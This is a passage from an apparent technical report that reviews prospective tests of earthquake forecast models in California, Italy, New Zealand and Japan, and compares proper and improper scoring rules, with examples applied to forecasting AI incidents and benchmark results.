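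Here λ₂ is the number of earthquakes the second forecast expects in the cell, summed over all magnitudes. The constant a sets the overall total, while b and c determine how strongly the second forecast raises or lowers HKJ's rates. A cell with a higher λ₂ never receives a lower multiplier. The researchers chose the values of a, b and c that best fit the earthquakes in the RELM test. They had 31 earthquakes to use for forecasts covering all of California, but only 20 to 22 for forecasts covering just the south.

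Fitting three constants to so few earthquakes improves the score even if the second forecast is useless, so Rhoades and colleagues subtracted a standard statistical penalty. The hybrid of HKJ and the strain forecast gained 0.74 per earthquake over HKJ, or 0.57 after the penalty. Five of the 14 two-forecast hybrids were significantly better than HKJ, far more than expected by chance. A three-forecast hybrid for southern California, which added PI, reached 0.79.

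The researchers described retrospective testing with an adjusted statistic as "a poor substitute for prospective testing" and warned that nobody can be certain they have eliminated overfitting. They submitted 16 hybrids to the CSEP testing centre.

Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, scored them on the 40 earthquakes of 2011 to 2020. None was significantly better than HKJ, and the most promising ones were worse:

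| Forecast combined with HKJ | Gain over HKJ, 2006–2010 | Gain over HKJ, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Strain | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Plate motion | about +0.25 | −0.42 |
| Fluctuation (PI) | about +0.25 | −0.71 |

Two hybrids performed about as well as HKJ across all of California. One used the forecast from large earthquakes since 1932, and the other used ALM, a forecast based on local differences in the ratio of small to large earthquakes. Both had scored significantly below HKJ on the earlier data after the penalty. Their multipliers varied little from cell to cell, so their forecasts were close to HKJ's. Hybrids that differed more from HKJ had scored better on the earlier data but generally did worse on the new earthquakes.

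The test was not fully prospective. Nobody could fit the hybrids until the RELM test ended, and the paper describing them appeared in December 2014, after 11 of the 40 earthquakes had happened. Any knowledge of those 11 would have helped the hybrids, so this flaw can't explain why they failed.

### Why the hybrids failed

Bayona and colleagues give four possible reasons. They favour the first, which is that the fits were unstable. With 31 earthquakes or fewer, the best values of a, b and c depend heavily on where a few of them struck, and another five years would have produced different values. Second, no large earthquake occurred on a major known fault in the second period, which put forecasts based on faults and deformation at a disadvantage. Third, some of the component forecasts became worse relative to HKJ. Fourth, multiplying the forecasts usually puts the hybrid below HKJ where the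 second forecast is low, and the hybrid then scores much worse than HKJ if an earthquake strikes there.

The strain forecast's results support the first reason over the third. On its own, the forecast moved closer to HKJ in the second period, from −0.53 to −0.29, but the hybrid containing it fell from +0.57 to −0.68. A decline in the strain forecast therefore cannot explain the hybrid's fall, which probably came from how the researchers had fitted the combination. The evidence is limited because only 13 test earthquakes struck the area that the strain forecast covers.

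Earlier, Bayona and Savran (2021), in *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California*, mainly blamed two clusters of earthquakes. On 28 December 2016, three earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 to 5.6 struck the same cell near Hawthorne, Nevada. In July 2019, the Ridgecrest sequence in California included shocks of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1. The scoring formula uses a Poisson distribution, which assigns almost no probability to such clusters.

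HKJ's score for the Hawthorne cell shows how severe the effect is. Its log-likelihood for any earthquake there was about −6, which implies an expected number (λ) of roughly 0.0025, or one chance in 400. The Poisson probability of exactly three earthquakes is then about λ³/6, or one in 400 million, and the log-likelihood falls to about −20. In reality, the first earthquake made the others much more likely. Over the decade, six of the 7,682 cells, each with more than one earthquake, accounted for 39% of HKJ's total location score.

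Bayona and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a binary score, which counts only whether a cell or bin had any earthquakes. The share from those six cells fell to 18%, and more forecasts passed the location test, but HKJ still failed it. HKJ had passed in the earlier study of 2011–2015, and the results differ partly because that study excluded aftershocks and ended before both clusters.

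The binary score barely changed the ranking. The comparison between forecasts divides earthquakes by magnitude as well as location, and the 40 earthquakes fell into 39 different bins, so there was almost no double counting to remove. So although the Poisson assumption was a defect in the location test, it does not explain why the hybrids scored worse than HKJ.

### Italy and the global forecast

In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues found that the leading models, by contrast, used fault information and earthquake catalogues going back more than a century. No model described the clustering of earthquakes adequately, but those with fault information came closer. The rankings were stable over time, which the researchers took as a sign that ten years can be enough to separate good forecasts from poor ones in Italy.

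Shorter periods gave less consistent results. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023), in *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?*, tested Italian forecasts on the 11 earthquakes from 2014 to 2021. One of the two best models used the smoothed locations of small earthquakes, much as HKJ does. An earlier test on earthquakes from 2009 to 2014 had ranked three other models highest, including Italy's official hazard model. Bayona and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the 2012 Emilia sequence, which accounted for 11 earthquakes in the earlier test and none in the later one.

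The experiments mainly tested GEAR1, a global forecast that combines smoothed data on past earthquakes with measurements of ground deformation. They compared it with 19 regional models in three of the world's best-monitored earthquake zones. GEAR1 came second in California, where the HKJ model led it by about 1.0 per earthquake, and third in Italy. It came first in New Zealand, where it beat the country's 2002 official hazard model by about 0.5 on 47 earthquakes.

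GEAR1's win in New Zealand should be discounted somewhat, because its data ran to 2013 and included a sequence that year in the Cook Strait, where several of the test earthquakes later struck. The regional models had no data after 2006, and the official model's developers had designed it to forecast only mainshocks. Even so, few would have expected a coarse global model to compete so well with local ones. In all three regions, forecasts did badly if they spread the risk very evenly or concentrated it in a few spots. Models in between, such as HKJ and GEAR1, did best.

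GEAR1 is a multiplicative hybrid like those that failed in California, but it was fitted to 1,085 earthquakes worldwide. In their paper on the hybrids, Bayona and colleagues report that it still outperformed its components after 651 new earthquakes. This strengthens the case that the Californian hybrids failed because they had too little data rather than because they multiplied forecasts.

### What a few dozen earthquakes can settle

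A few dozen earthquakes are enough to reveal large differences between forecasts. HKJ outperformed the same five models in two separate periods, and its lead over the forecast based on large earthquakes since 1932 exceeded 1.6 per earthquake both times. New earthquakes also showed that the hybrids' apparent gains were illusory, though those gains had remained after a statistical penalty.

Small differences are much harder to establish. If the log ratios between two forecasts have a standard deviation of 1, HKJ's lead of 0.31 over PI in the first five years would fall short of significance even if all 31 earthquakes were independent. A gain of 0.25, like those first reported for two of the hybrids, would need about 64 independent earthquakes to reach significance. California had 71 in the fifteen years from 2006 to 2020, so at that rate collecting 64 would take more than 13 years. Even then,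 a true gain of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

The actual wait would be longer because the earthquakes are not independent. One of RELM's 31 earthquakes was the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in northern Mexico in April 2010, and Lee and colleagues linked 16 of the other 30 to it. More than half the earthquakes in the first test therefore came from one area, and a forecast that happened to give a high rate there would have gained a large advantage.

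The results also provide little evidence about how well the models forecast the most damaging earthquakes. RELM set its threshold near magnitude 5 because only about two earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more could be expected in five years. Strader and colleagues counted four such mainshocks in ten years and concluded that they could not assess how well the models forecast large earthquakes. UCERF2 and NSHMP gave the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake a higher likelihood than HKJ did. HKJ also forecasts low rates along parts of the San Andreas fault that have few small earthquakes, although geological evidence indicates that large ones occur there. Bayona and colleagues suggest that forecasts based on faults and deformation could perform better relative to HKJ once large earthquakes occur on the major known faults.

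## What daily earthquake forecasts found, and what testing has not improved

Most of CSEP's daily forecasts for California started at magnitude 3.95 instead of 4.95, so they could be tested on many more earthquakes. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 597 struck the testing region, compared with 71 in fifteen years for the five-year forecasts. Bayona and colleagues' 2026 analysis covered 51,625 next-day forecasts from 27 models, the largest blind test in the field, and focused on the 21 models with the lower threshold.

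### How ETAS works

Of the 25 models that Serafini and colleagues describe, ten are versions of ETAS and six more combine an ETAS component with something else. In ETAS, every earthquake raises the rate of further earthquakes around it for a while. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, write the rate at time t and place x as

λ(t, x) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ, rᵢ, mᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, which in the Californian versions differs from place to place. The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, where tᵢ is the time of each one, rᵢ its distance from x and mᵢ its magnitude. In their version,

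g(t, r, m) = k e^(a(m − M)) e^(−t/τ) / [(t + c)^(1+ω) (r² + d e^(γ(m − M)))^(1+ρ)]

M is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, and the other letters are constants that the modeller fits to past earthquakes. The factor containing a sets how many aftershocks an earthquake produces. If a is 2.3, a magnitude 7 earthquake produces ten times as many as a magnitude 6. The first bracket in the denominator makes the rate fall with time, a pattern called the Omori law. When ω and c are small, the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day. The second bracket makes the rate fall with distance. The sum includes aftershocks, so they also raise the rate, much as each infected person in an epidemic can infect others.

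STEP, the main alternative, also has a background and an aftershock component, but it uses the larger of the two instead of adding them. It adjusts its aftershock settings to each sequence as new earthquakes occur.

HKJ, the reference forecast for this test, gives each place the same earthquake rate every day. On a quiet day, ETAS differs little from a constant-rate forecast like this, because most of its rate comes from the background. After a large earthquake, most of the ETAS rate near the rupture comes from the terms it adds for earlier earthquakes. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that during major aftershock sequences, models like ETAS gave probabilities 100 to 1,000 times higher than constant-rate models did, which is about what theory implies.

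### Numbers, places and magnitudes

In the published paper, about 95% of the models matched the number of earthquakes under the negative binomial test, but only two of the 21 passed the Poisson test. The preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, had reported that about a quarter of the models matched the number. The raw totals are easier to interpret. Nine models forecast a total within 20% of the observed number. STEPJAVA, the Java version of STEP, forecast 254 earthquakes over about eight years, and 246 occurred in its region. An early version of ETAS forecast 678 over eleven years, and 579 occurred.

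A model can forecast the total number of earthquakes over several years well and still be wrong on the days that matter most. Every available model forecast too few earthquakes for the days of the magnitude 6.5 Ferndale earthquake in January 2010, the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake that April and the Mendocino earthquake in March 2014, and for the first day of the Brawley swarm in August 2012. The forecasts came out at midnight, before the main shock, and nothing in the catalogue indicated that one was coming. After El Mayor–Cucapah, the models continued to forecast too few earthquakes for about two days before ETAS and STEP caught up. In the two weeks after the other three events, more than 80% of the models were consistent with the daily counts.

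That last result is weaker than it sounds. California averaged about 0.15 earthquakes a day above the threshold, so on an ordinary day almost any sensible forecast passes if zero or one occurs. The daily number test is hard to pass only during an earthquake sequence, and the models did worst at the start of sequences.

To test the forecast locations, Bayona and colleagues calculated the fraction of simulated catalogues that scored lower than the real one on each day with at least one earthquake. If a model is right, these fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many days. Fifteen of the 21 models passed. In the week after El Mayor–Cucapah, STEP's fraction was 0.00 because it concentrated the risk in too few cells, and the early ETAS version's was 0.99 because it spread the risk too widely. Models that adjusted their smoothing to the local density of earthquakes did better.

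All the models passed CSEP's magnitude test, and all but STEPJAVA passed a second, stricter one, which explains the 95% figure for magnitudes. These results are little evidence of individual models' skill, because most of the models use some form of the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The test mainly confirmed that law. STEPJAVA forecast relatively more earthquakes between magnitudes 6 and 7, and none of magnitude 6 or more occurred in its region while it was running.

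### When daily updating helped

Models joined and left the experiment at different times, so the researchers compared them with HKJ in six separate periods. The gain below is per active cell, and the last column shows it as a likelihood ratio.

| Period | Earthquakes | Leading model | Gain over HKJ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007–Jan 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Jan 2009–Sep 2010 | 214 | STEP and early ETAS | 5.85 | 350 |
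| Sep 2010–Jul 2012 | 72 (smaller region) | STEPJAVA | 2.12 | 8 |
| Jul–Oct 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81 (not significant) | 2.2 |
| Jan 2013–Jul 2016 | 131 | ETAS combined with a smoothing model | 4.16 | 64 |
| Oct 2016–Aug 2018 | 38 | ETAS with a changing background rate | 1.91 | 7 |

The two largest gains came in the periods with the largest aftershock sequences. Before comparing two forecasts, the researchers rescaled both to the number of bins that had earthquakes. The gains therefore mainly reflect how well a model forecast where earthquakes would occur, and exclude most of the advantage of forecasting the higher rate.

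Nine of the 27 earthquakes in the fourth period came from the Brawley swarm, all on a single day. A swarm is a cluster without one dominant shock, and its activity does not follow the Omori law. HKJ did not account for the swarm but performed about as well as most of the daily models.

### Did the models improve?

Newer models led in the last two periods, and older ones tended to come last. Bayona and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" of improvement over time. But the comparison is incomplete because the original STEP left the experiment in January 2013, after only four months alongside most of the newer models. It had been the best or joint best model in three of the first four periods, and its Java version had led in the other.

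One comparison avoids that problem and, unlike most blind tests, isolates a single modelling decision. Two versions of ETAS ran over the same days on the same data and differed only in how widely they smoothed the background map. The version with narrower smoothing forecast significantly better between January 2013 and July 2016, so the smoothing must account for the difference.

The evidence for using smaller earthquakes is weaker. Models calibrated on earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above scored somewhat better than their counterparts calibrated on magnitude 3 and above, with a gain of 0.30 for one pair. But the supplement by Bayona and colleagues reports that these gains were not statistically significant, even with 147 to 188 earthquakes. The gains are consistent with what made HKJ successful, which is a reason to take them seriously.

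The most elaborate Californian model was not in the blind test. UCERF3-ETAS combines ETAS with a map of faults and the assumption that a fault that has recently slipped needs time to build up stress again. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) ran it for each day from August 2008 to August 2018, using only earthquakes from before that day began. They checked the forecasts, each made up of 100,000 simulated catalogues, against 17,655 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. The forecast numbers of earthquakes were generally consistent with the observed numbers, including during the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence. UCERF3-ETAS beat the older CSEP models in most periods. During swarms, it did no better than models that learn the pattern of clustering from the data without assuming a formula, and sometimes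 did worse.

The comparison gives UCERF3-ETAS an advantage. Its developers published it in 2017, after they had seen nearly all the test earthquakes, whereas each CSEP forecast was locked the day before it applied. Three of its developers also took part in the evaluation. Given the failure of the Californian hybrids, its lead needs to be confirmed on new earthquakes.

Machine learning has not yet beaten ETAS either, at least in a comparison on Californian data by Stockman and colleagues. They tested five neural models with previously reported successes in earthquake forecasting. Those successes came partly from a flawed test on Japanese data. Its designers had alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from the aftershocks of an earthquake it then had to forecast. They had also excluded November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, though that period included the largest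 earthquake ever recorded in Japan.

### Large earthquakes and Tohoku

The daily test has plenty of data only because it counts small earthquakes. For the models that started at magnitude 4.95, one evaluation period contained seven earthquakes and another contained six, which fell in only four cells. With seven earthquakes and a standard deviation of 1, a model would need a gain of about 0.9 per earthquake to show a significant lead by the t-test described earlier. Most real differences between good models are smaller.

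Japan's experiment showed that a very large earthquake creates another difficulty. The experiment began in November 2009 with 105 models, which issued forecasts for one day, three months, one year or three years. Yokoi, Nanjo and colleagues report in *CSEP-Japan* that before March 2011 all the one-day models passed every test in more than 90% of rounds. The magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake struck off the north-east coast on 11 March 2011.

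One-year forecasts already in force could not account for the Tohoku earthquake. The earthquakes it triggered dominated the record, and Schorlemmer and colleagues write that the one-year forecasts "became meaningless". A related experiment suggests that the problem was the expected number of earthquakes. Tsuruoka and Hirata's *An earthquake forecast experiment in the northwest Pacific using RI model* tested maps of past seismicity as one-year forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more. The maps passed all the tests in the first two rounds. In the round that included Tohoku, the researchers report that the maps passed only the location test and the conditional likelihood test, both of which ignore the total number of earthquakes. On that coarse grid, the maps still showed roughly where earthquakes would strike, but the expected numbers were probably far too low.

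Daily models can recover after a large earthquake because they take in the new earthquakes, but they don't recover at once. *One-day earthquake forecasting experiment in Japan after the 2011 Tohoku-oki earthquake* describes a retrospective test in which all the models failed immediately after the main shock. In *Predictability study on the aftershock sequence following the 2011 Tohoku-Oki, Japan, earthquake*, Nanjo, Tsuruoka and colleagues (2012) found that at least one model passed on most combinations of day and test, but that all of them had difficulty with the days just after the main shock. A pass by one of several models is a weak result, because nobody could have known beforehand which model to use. Nanjo and colleagues used the preliminary earthquake catalogue, which is available immediately but often incomplete, and reached the same conclusion with the final one.

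Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend experiments in which models can update after every earthquake instead of at fixed intervals. This would help with forecasting aftershocks but would not have helped with the Tohoku earthquake itself.

### Criticism from inside CSEP

Frederic Schoenberg, a statistician, and Danijel Schorlemmer, who helped to build CSEP, think the testing has been worthwhile. But in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, they write that CSEP "has not yet come close" to what people hoped of it. Many had expected clear improvements in forecasting large earthquakes, and progress has been very small.

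Schoenberg and Schorlemmer argue that most versions of ETAS are scarcely better at forecasting the largest earthquakes than a model with a constant rate everywhere. ETAS draws each earthquake's magnitude at random, regardless of earlier earthquakes, so the proportion of large earthquakes is the same at all times and places. Their claim is probably a little too strong, because when ETAS raises the overall rate it also raises the chance of a large earthquake. Under the usual magnitude law, about one in 1,100 earthquakes above magnitude 3.95 reaches magnitude 7. On an average day in California, this implies about a one in 7,600 chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake. If ETAS forecasts five earthquakes above magnitude 3.95 for the next day, the chance rises to about one in 220. That is a large relative increase, but few authorities could act on it, and it occurs only after smaller earthquakes. Schoenberg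 and Schorlemmer themselves cite a study of simulated earthquakes in which ETAS made about 20% of the largest events forecastable.

Their next criticism is that, to their knowledge, CSEP has never influenced how official hazard models treat large ruptures on known faults. These ruptures account for most of the hazard in the models, which guide building codes and insurance. CSEP treats an earthquake as a point, but a large one can break hundreds of kilometres of fault, and the problem of matching ruptures to faults remains unsolved. CSEP has therefore most thoroughly tested the part of the models that contributes least to the hazard.

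They also complain that test results rarely show modellers what to change. Any of several components may cause a low location score, and combining models makes the cause harder to find, because bad models end up in the mixture "like rotten fruit in a milkshake". The two ETAS versions with different smoothing show that a test can identify a cause if modellers submit pairs that differ in one respect, but most entries were not designed that way.

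### Weighting earthquakes by importance

Log-likelihood gives the same reward for forecasting a magnitude 3 earthquake as for a magnitude 7. Since people care far more about the second, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer propose a measure that looks only at the largest events:

Q = mean{λᵢ : mᵢ ≥ m₀.₉₅} / mean{λ(t, x, y, m)}

The score is the model's average rate at the times, places and magnitudes of the largest 5% of earthquakes, divided by its average rate at several thousand points chosen at random from the whole range of times, places and magnitudes. A model with the same rate everywhere scores about 1. A score of 10 means that the model's average rate at the points where large earthquakes occurred was ten times its average rate at the random points.

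Q addresses a real defect but has its own problems. Under the usual magnitude law, the largest 5% of earthquakes above magnitude 3.95 are those above about 5.25. In the Californian test, that would be about 30 of the 597 earthquakes, most of them still moderate. Raising the cut-off to magnitude 7 would leave only El Mayor–Cucapah. Forecasts of AI catastrophes will face the same shortage of events.

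Q also averages the rates rather than their logarithms, so one success with a very high rate can make up for many failures. Suppose model A gives each of 30 large earthquakes ten times the average rate, while model B gives one of them 400 times the average and the other 29 a rate of zero, which means they could not happen. A scores 10 and B scores 13.3. A modeller can also raise Q by exaggerating the share of large earthquakes. Over the magnitude range of the daily forecasts, a uniform map with a realistic magnitude distribution scores about 0.3, whereas one that treats all magnitudes as equally likely scores 1.

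Schoenberg and Schorlemmer suggest checking the overall rate separately with the number test, but this would not catch either fault. Their other suggestions are safer. They propose calculating information gain only for the earthquakes of most concern, which would work if testers fixed a higher magnitude threshold in advance and scored every bin above it, including the empty ones. They also propose weighting earthquakes by energy or potential damage. Neither change would give testers more large earthquakes to score, so Schoenberg and Schorlemmer also want more testing on a global scale. CSEP's global grid has more than six million cells, and some tests on it cannot reliably reject even uninformative forecasts, so the grid needs larger cells where earthquakes are few.

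Nobody knows how much better any model could become. CSEP's comparisons measure a model's gain over its rivals. In *Advances in earthquake forecasting and predictability limits*, Zhuang and Sornette distinguish this gain from the total predictability of earthquakes, which is the gap between complete randomness and the process that generates them. ETAS may lead because it is close to the limit of predictability, or because few people have tried anything very different.

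### What forecasting agencies have adopted

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer defend CSEP as "a kind of gold standard" for statistics. They say that many wildfire models are too poorly defined to test, and that epidemiologists pay little attention to how well their standard models fit. They also compare CSEP with randomised trials in medicine, which discredited treatments that earlier studies had promoted. A system that can reject bad models is valuable even before good ones exist, and the Californian hybrids are an example.

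CSEP's clearest practical influence is on UCERF3, the official Californian model. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that UCERF3's developers adopted HKJ's method of smoothing small earthquakes because of HKJ's performance. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer accept this, but note that the method is only one option for the background part of UCERF3. Schorlemmer and colleagues also say that the demonstrated skill of ETAS models provided the basis for UCERF3-ETAS, which the USGS has run after notable earthquakes such as Ridgecrest in 2019.

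In New Zealand, scientists used models under CSEP evaluation to issue forecasts and estimate hazard during the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010–2012 and after the Kaikōura earthquake of 2016. According to Bayona and colleagues, the ETAS forecast matched the total number of earthquakes in the six months after the first Canterbury shock, which included the destructive Christchurch earthquake. After Kaikōura, however, both ETAS and STEP forecast too many earthquakes.

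Italy's civil protection agency receives forecasts from a weighted combination of CSEP-tested models, including local versions of ETAS and STEP. Since 2013 the system has produced a forecast for the coming week every midnight, and another after any earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. The forecasts have generally matched the earthquakes that followed, but they underestimated the number of earthquakes in the Amatrice–Norcia sequence of 2016–2017, probably because the catalogue missed many small shocks in the first days. The operators corrected for this during the sequence.

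These cases show that agencies use the kinds of models CSEP tests, but not that they adopted them because of the tests. ETAS dates from 1988, and the full results of the Californian daily experiment appeared only in 2026, long after Italy and New Zealand had started issuing forecasts. Agencies have also been slow to adopt models even when the evidence for them is good. The USGS's automated aftershock system still uses a 1989 model that attributes every aftershock to a single main shock, although an ETAS replacement is in development. The Italian modellers last updated their parameters in April 2009.

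## How to score forecasts of rare and fast-moving events

CSEP compares forecasts by log-likelihood, but many other scores exist. Anyone testing AI forecasts would have to choose one before the first event, and a bad choice would waste the effort of locking the forecasts. Forecasters can improve some scores by stating something other than what they believe. For example, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer's Q rises when a modeller exaggerates the share of large earthquakes. Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster expects her best result from stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other answer does equally well.

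### Yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Some tournaments double these numbers.

If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

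q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right reflects how unpredictable the event is and, as the statistician David Aldous notes, is the same for every contestant. The second term is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Its expected value is

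q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

As p changes, this rises or falls at the rate

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

The rate is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q. The expected score therefore peaks at p = q, so the log score is also strictly proper.

Like CSEP's information gain, the difference between two forecasters' total log scores measures relative likelihood. If the questions are independent, a lead of 3 means that the outcomes were about 20 times as probable under the leader's forecasts as under the other forecaster's.

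### Numerical questions

Suppose the question is how many serious AI incidents a public register will list next year. A forecaster can answer with quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. If her 90% quantile is 40, she sees a 90% chance of 40 incidents or fewer. For a quantile of level α, a forecast x and an outcome y, the quantile score is

α(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − α)(x − y) otherwise

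Lower scores are again better. With a 90% quantile of 40, an outcome of 50 scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, while an outcome of 30 scores only 0.1 × 10 = 1. Raising x by one lowers the score by 0.9 when the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.1 when the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when the chance of a higher outcome is 10%, which is the definition of a 90% quantile, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantile they believe.

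The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution. It takes the Brier score for "the outcome will be x or less" at every possible x and adds them up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y was x or less and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the best result on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) can only be 50%, 60%, 70% or 80%, and it turns out to be 80%. Forecaster A gave the four results probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and forecaster B gave them 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. A's cumulative probabilities at 50%, 60% and 70% were 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and a perfect forecast would have had 0 at all three. The possible results are ten points apart, so A's CRPS is 10 × (0² + 0.1² + 0.9²) = 8.2 points. B's is 10 × (0.8² + 0.9² + 0.9²) = 22.6 points. They tie on the log score because each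 gave the actual result a probability of 0.1.

Whether a near miss deserves credit depends on what the forecast is for. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compared two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first expected 60 with a wide spread, and the second expected 80 with a narrower one. The log score slightly favoured the first, because its wider spread made 190 a little less improbable. The weighted interval score, which combines the scores of several quantiles and approximates CRPS, favoured the second, because its quantiles were closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the second was arguably more useful for someone planning hospital beds. The forecasting website Metaculus surveyed its users on the same choice, found them fairly evenly split, and kept a log score for numerical questions.

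When forecasters supply only an expected number of events x, as in CSEP's tables, testers can use the Poisson score, x − y ln x, where y is the observed number. If the true mean is μ, the expected score is x − μ ln x, which is lowest at x = μ. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) points out that this holds whether or not the counts follow a Poisson distribution. So although clustering makes CSEP's number test unreliable, CSEP's basic score remains proper.

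Squared error is also a valid score for expected numbers, but it can rank a different model first. Brehmer and colleagues scored five models on weekly forecasts for Italy between 2005 and 2020. A version of ETAS had the lowest squared error, but a weighted combination of three models had the lowest Poisson score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. All proper scores put the true probabilities first, but they weigh errors differently.

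### Plausible scores that reward the wrong forecast

The simplest scoring method, which gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened, rewards them for understating the chance of a rare event. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. A forecaster who gives a six its true probability, 1/6, has an expected score of 0.72. If she says 5% instead, her expected score rises to 0.80, and if she says zero, it rises to 0.83.

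*Forecasting* (2020) lists this linear score among the improper scores still in common use, together with the percentage improvement in Brier score over a reference forecast. The percentage can mislead anyone trying to measure skill. Suppose the true probability and the reference forecast are both 10%. The reference scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the percentage weights an error 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. If testers calculate the percentage question by question, a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering about 0.14% instead of 10%. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it solves the problem.

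The parimutuel gambling score, a more serious proposal, let seismologists compare different types of forecast, including incomplete ones, and CSEP researchers used it to rank models. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved that the score is improper in general.

Each forecaster bets one unit on each question, placing p on the event and 1 − p against it. Those who bet on the actual outcome share the whole pool in proportion to their bets. If the average forecast is p̄, a forecaster's net gain is

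p/p̄ − 1 if the event happens, and (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if it doesn't

Take an event with a true probability of 10% and three forecasters who say 10%, 5% and 30%. The average forecast is 15%.

| Forecast | Gain if it happens | Gain if it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | −0.33 | +0.06 | +0.020 |
| 5% | −0.67 | +0.12 | +0.039 |
| 30% | +1.00 | −0.18 | −0.059 |

The last column weights the two before it by 10% and 90%. The forecaster who said 5% expects to win twice as much as the one who was right. In general, the expected gain is

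(p − p̄)(q − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Here the true probability q is below the average forecast, so the second bracket is negative, and a forecaster gains by being further below the average than the others. The 30% forecaster has bet too much on the event, and whoever bets most against the event collects the largest share of that money. If the 5% forecaster had said zero, they would also have beaten the correct forecast, by 0.038 to 0.010.

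With two forecasters the score is proper, because the expected gain is proportional to the difference between their Brier scores. But some testers had matched each model separately against a shared reference and compared the winnings, which reintroduces the bias. Serafini and colleagues calculated the effect for 10,000 bins, a true probability of 0.1% and a reference forecast of 0.5%. This method ranked a forecast of 0.033% above the correct one 33% of the time and almost never ranked the correct one higher. The log score ranked the correct forecast higher 30% of the time and the wrong one higher 0.05% of the time, and was otherwise inconclusive.

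A score can compare forecasters with each other without having this fault. Metaculus's "Peer score" is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question. Her forecast doesn't affect that average, so she still gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

### When the event is rare

Suppose a certain kind of AI accident has a true probability of 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. The expected difference between their log scores is

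0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0230 − 0.0090 = 0.0141

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a lead of ln 20, or 3.00. Dividing that by 0.0141 gives 213 independent questions, each covering a year.

Even that is only an average, and the actual result depends on a handful of accidents. Each accident multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecast by 10, while each question without an accident divides them by about 1.009.

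| Accidents in 213 questions | Probability | Odds for the 1% forecast | Ahead on log score | Ahead on Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.15 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 to 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 15 to 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 or more | 36% | at least 149 to 1 | 1% | 1% |

The odds pass 20 to 1 only if there are three or more accidents, which happens only about a third of the time with 213 questions. With 400 questions, the chance of passing 20 to 1 rises to about 76%.

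The expected Brier gap is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per question, compared with an unavoidable expected score of 0.0099. The gap is small partly because of the units. How often the worse forecaster leads is more important. After 213 questions, that happens 37% of the time on the Brier score but only 12% of the time on the log score (last two columns of the table).

The log score is better than the Brier score at identifying forecasters who underestimate a rare danger, but worse at identifying those who overestimate it. If the true probability were 0.1%, the 1% forecaster would wrongly lead about 19% of the time on the log score and about 2% of the time on the Brier score. For serious accidents, underestimates are usually the more harmful mistake.

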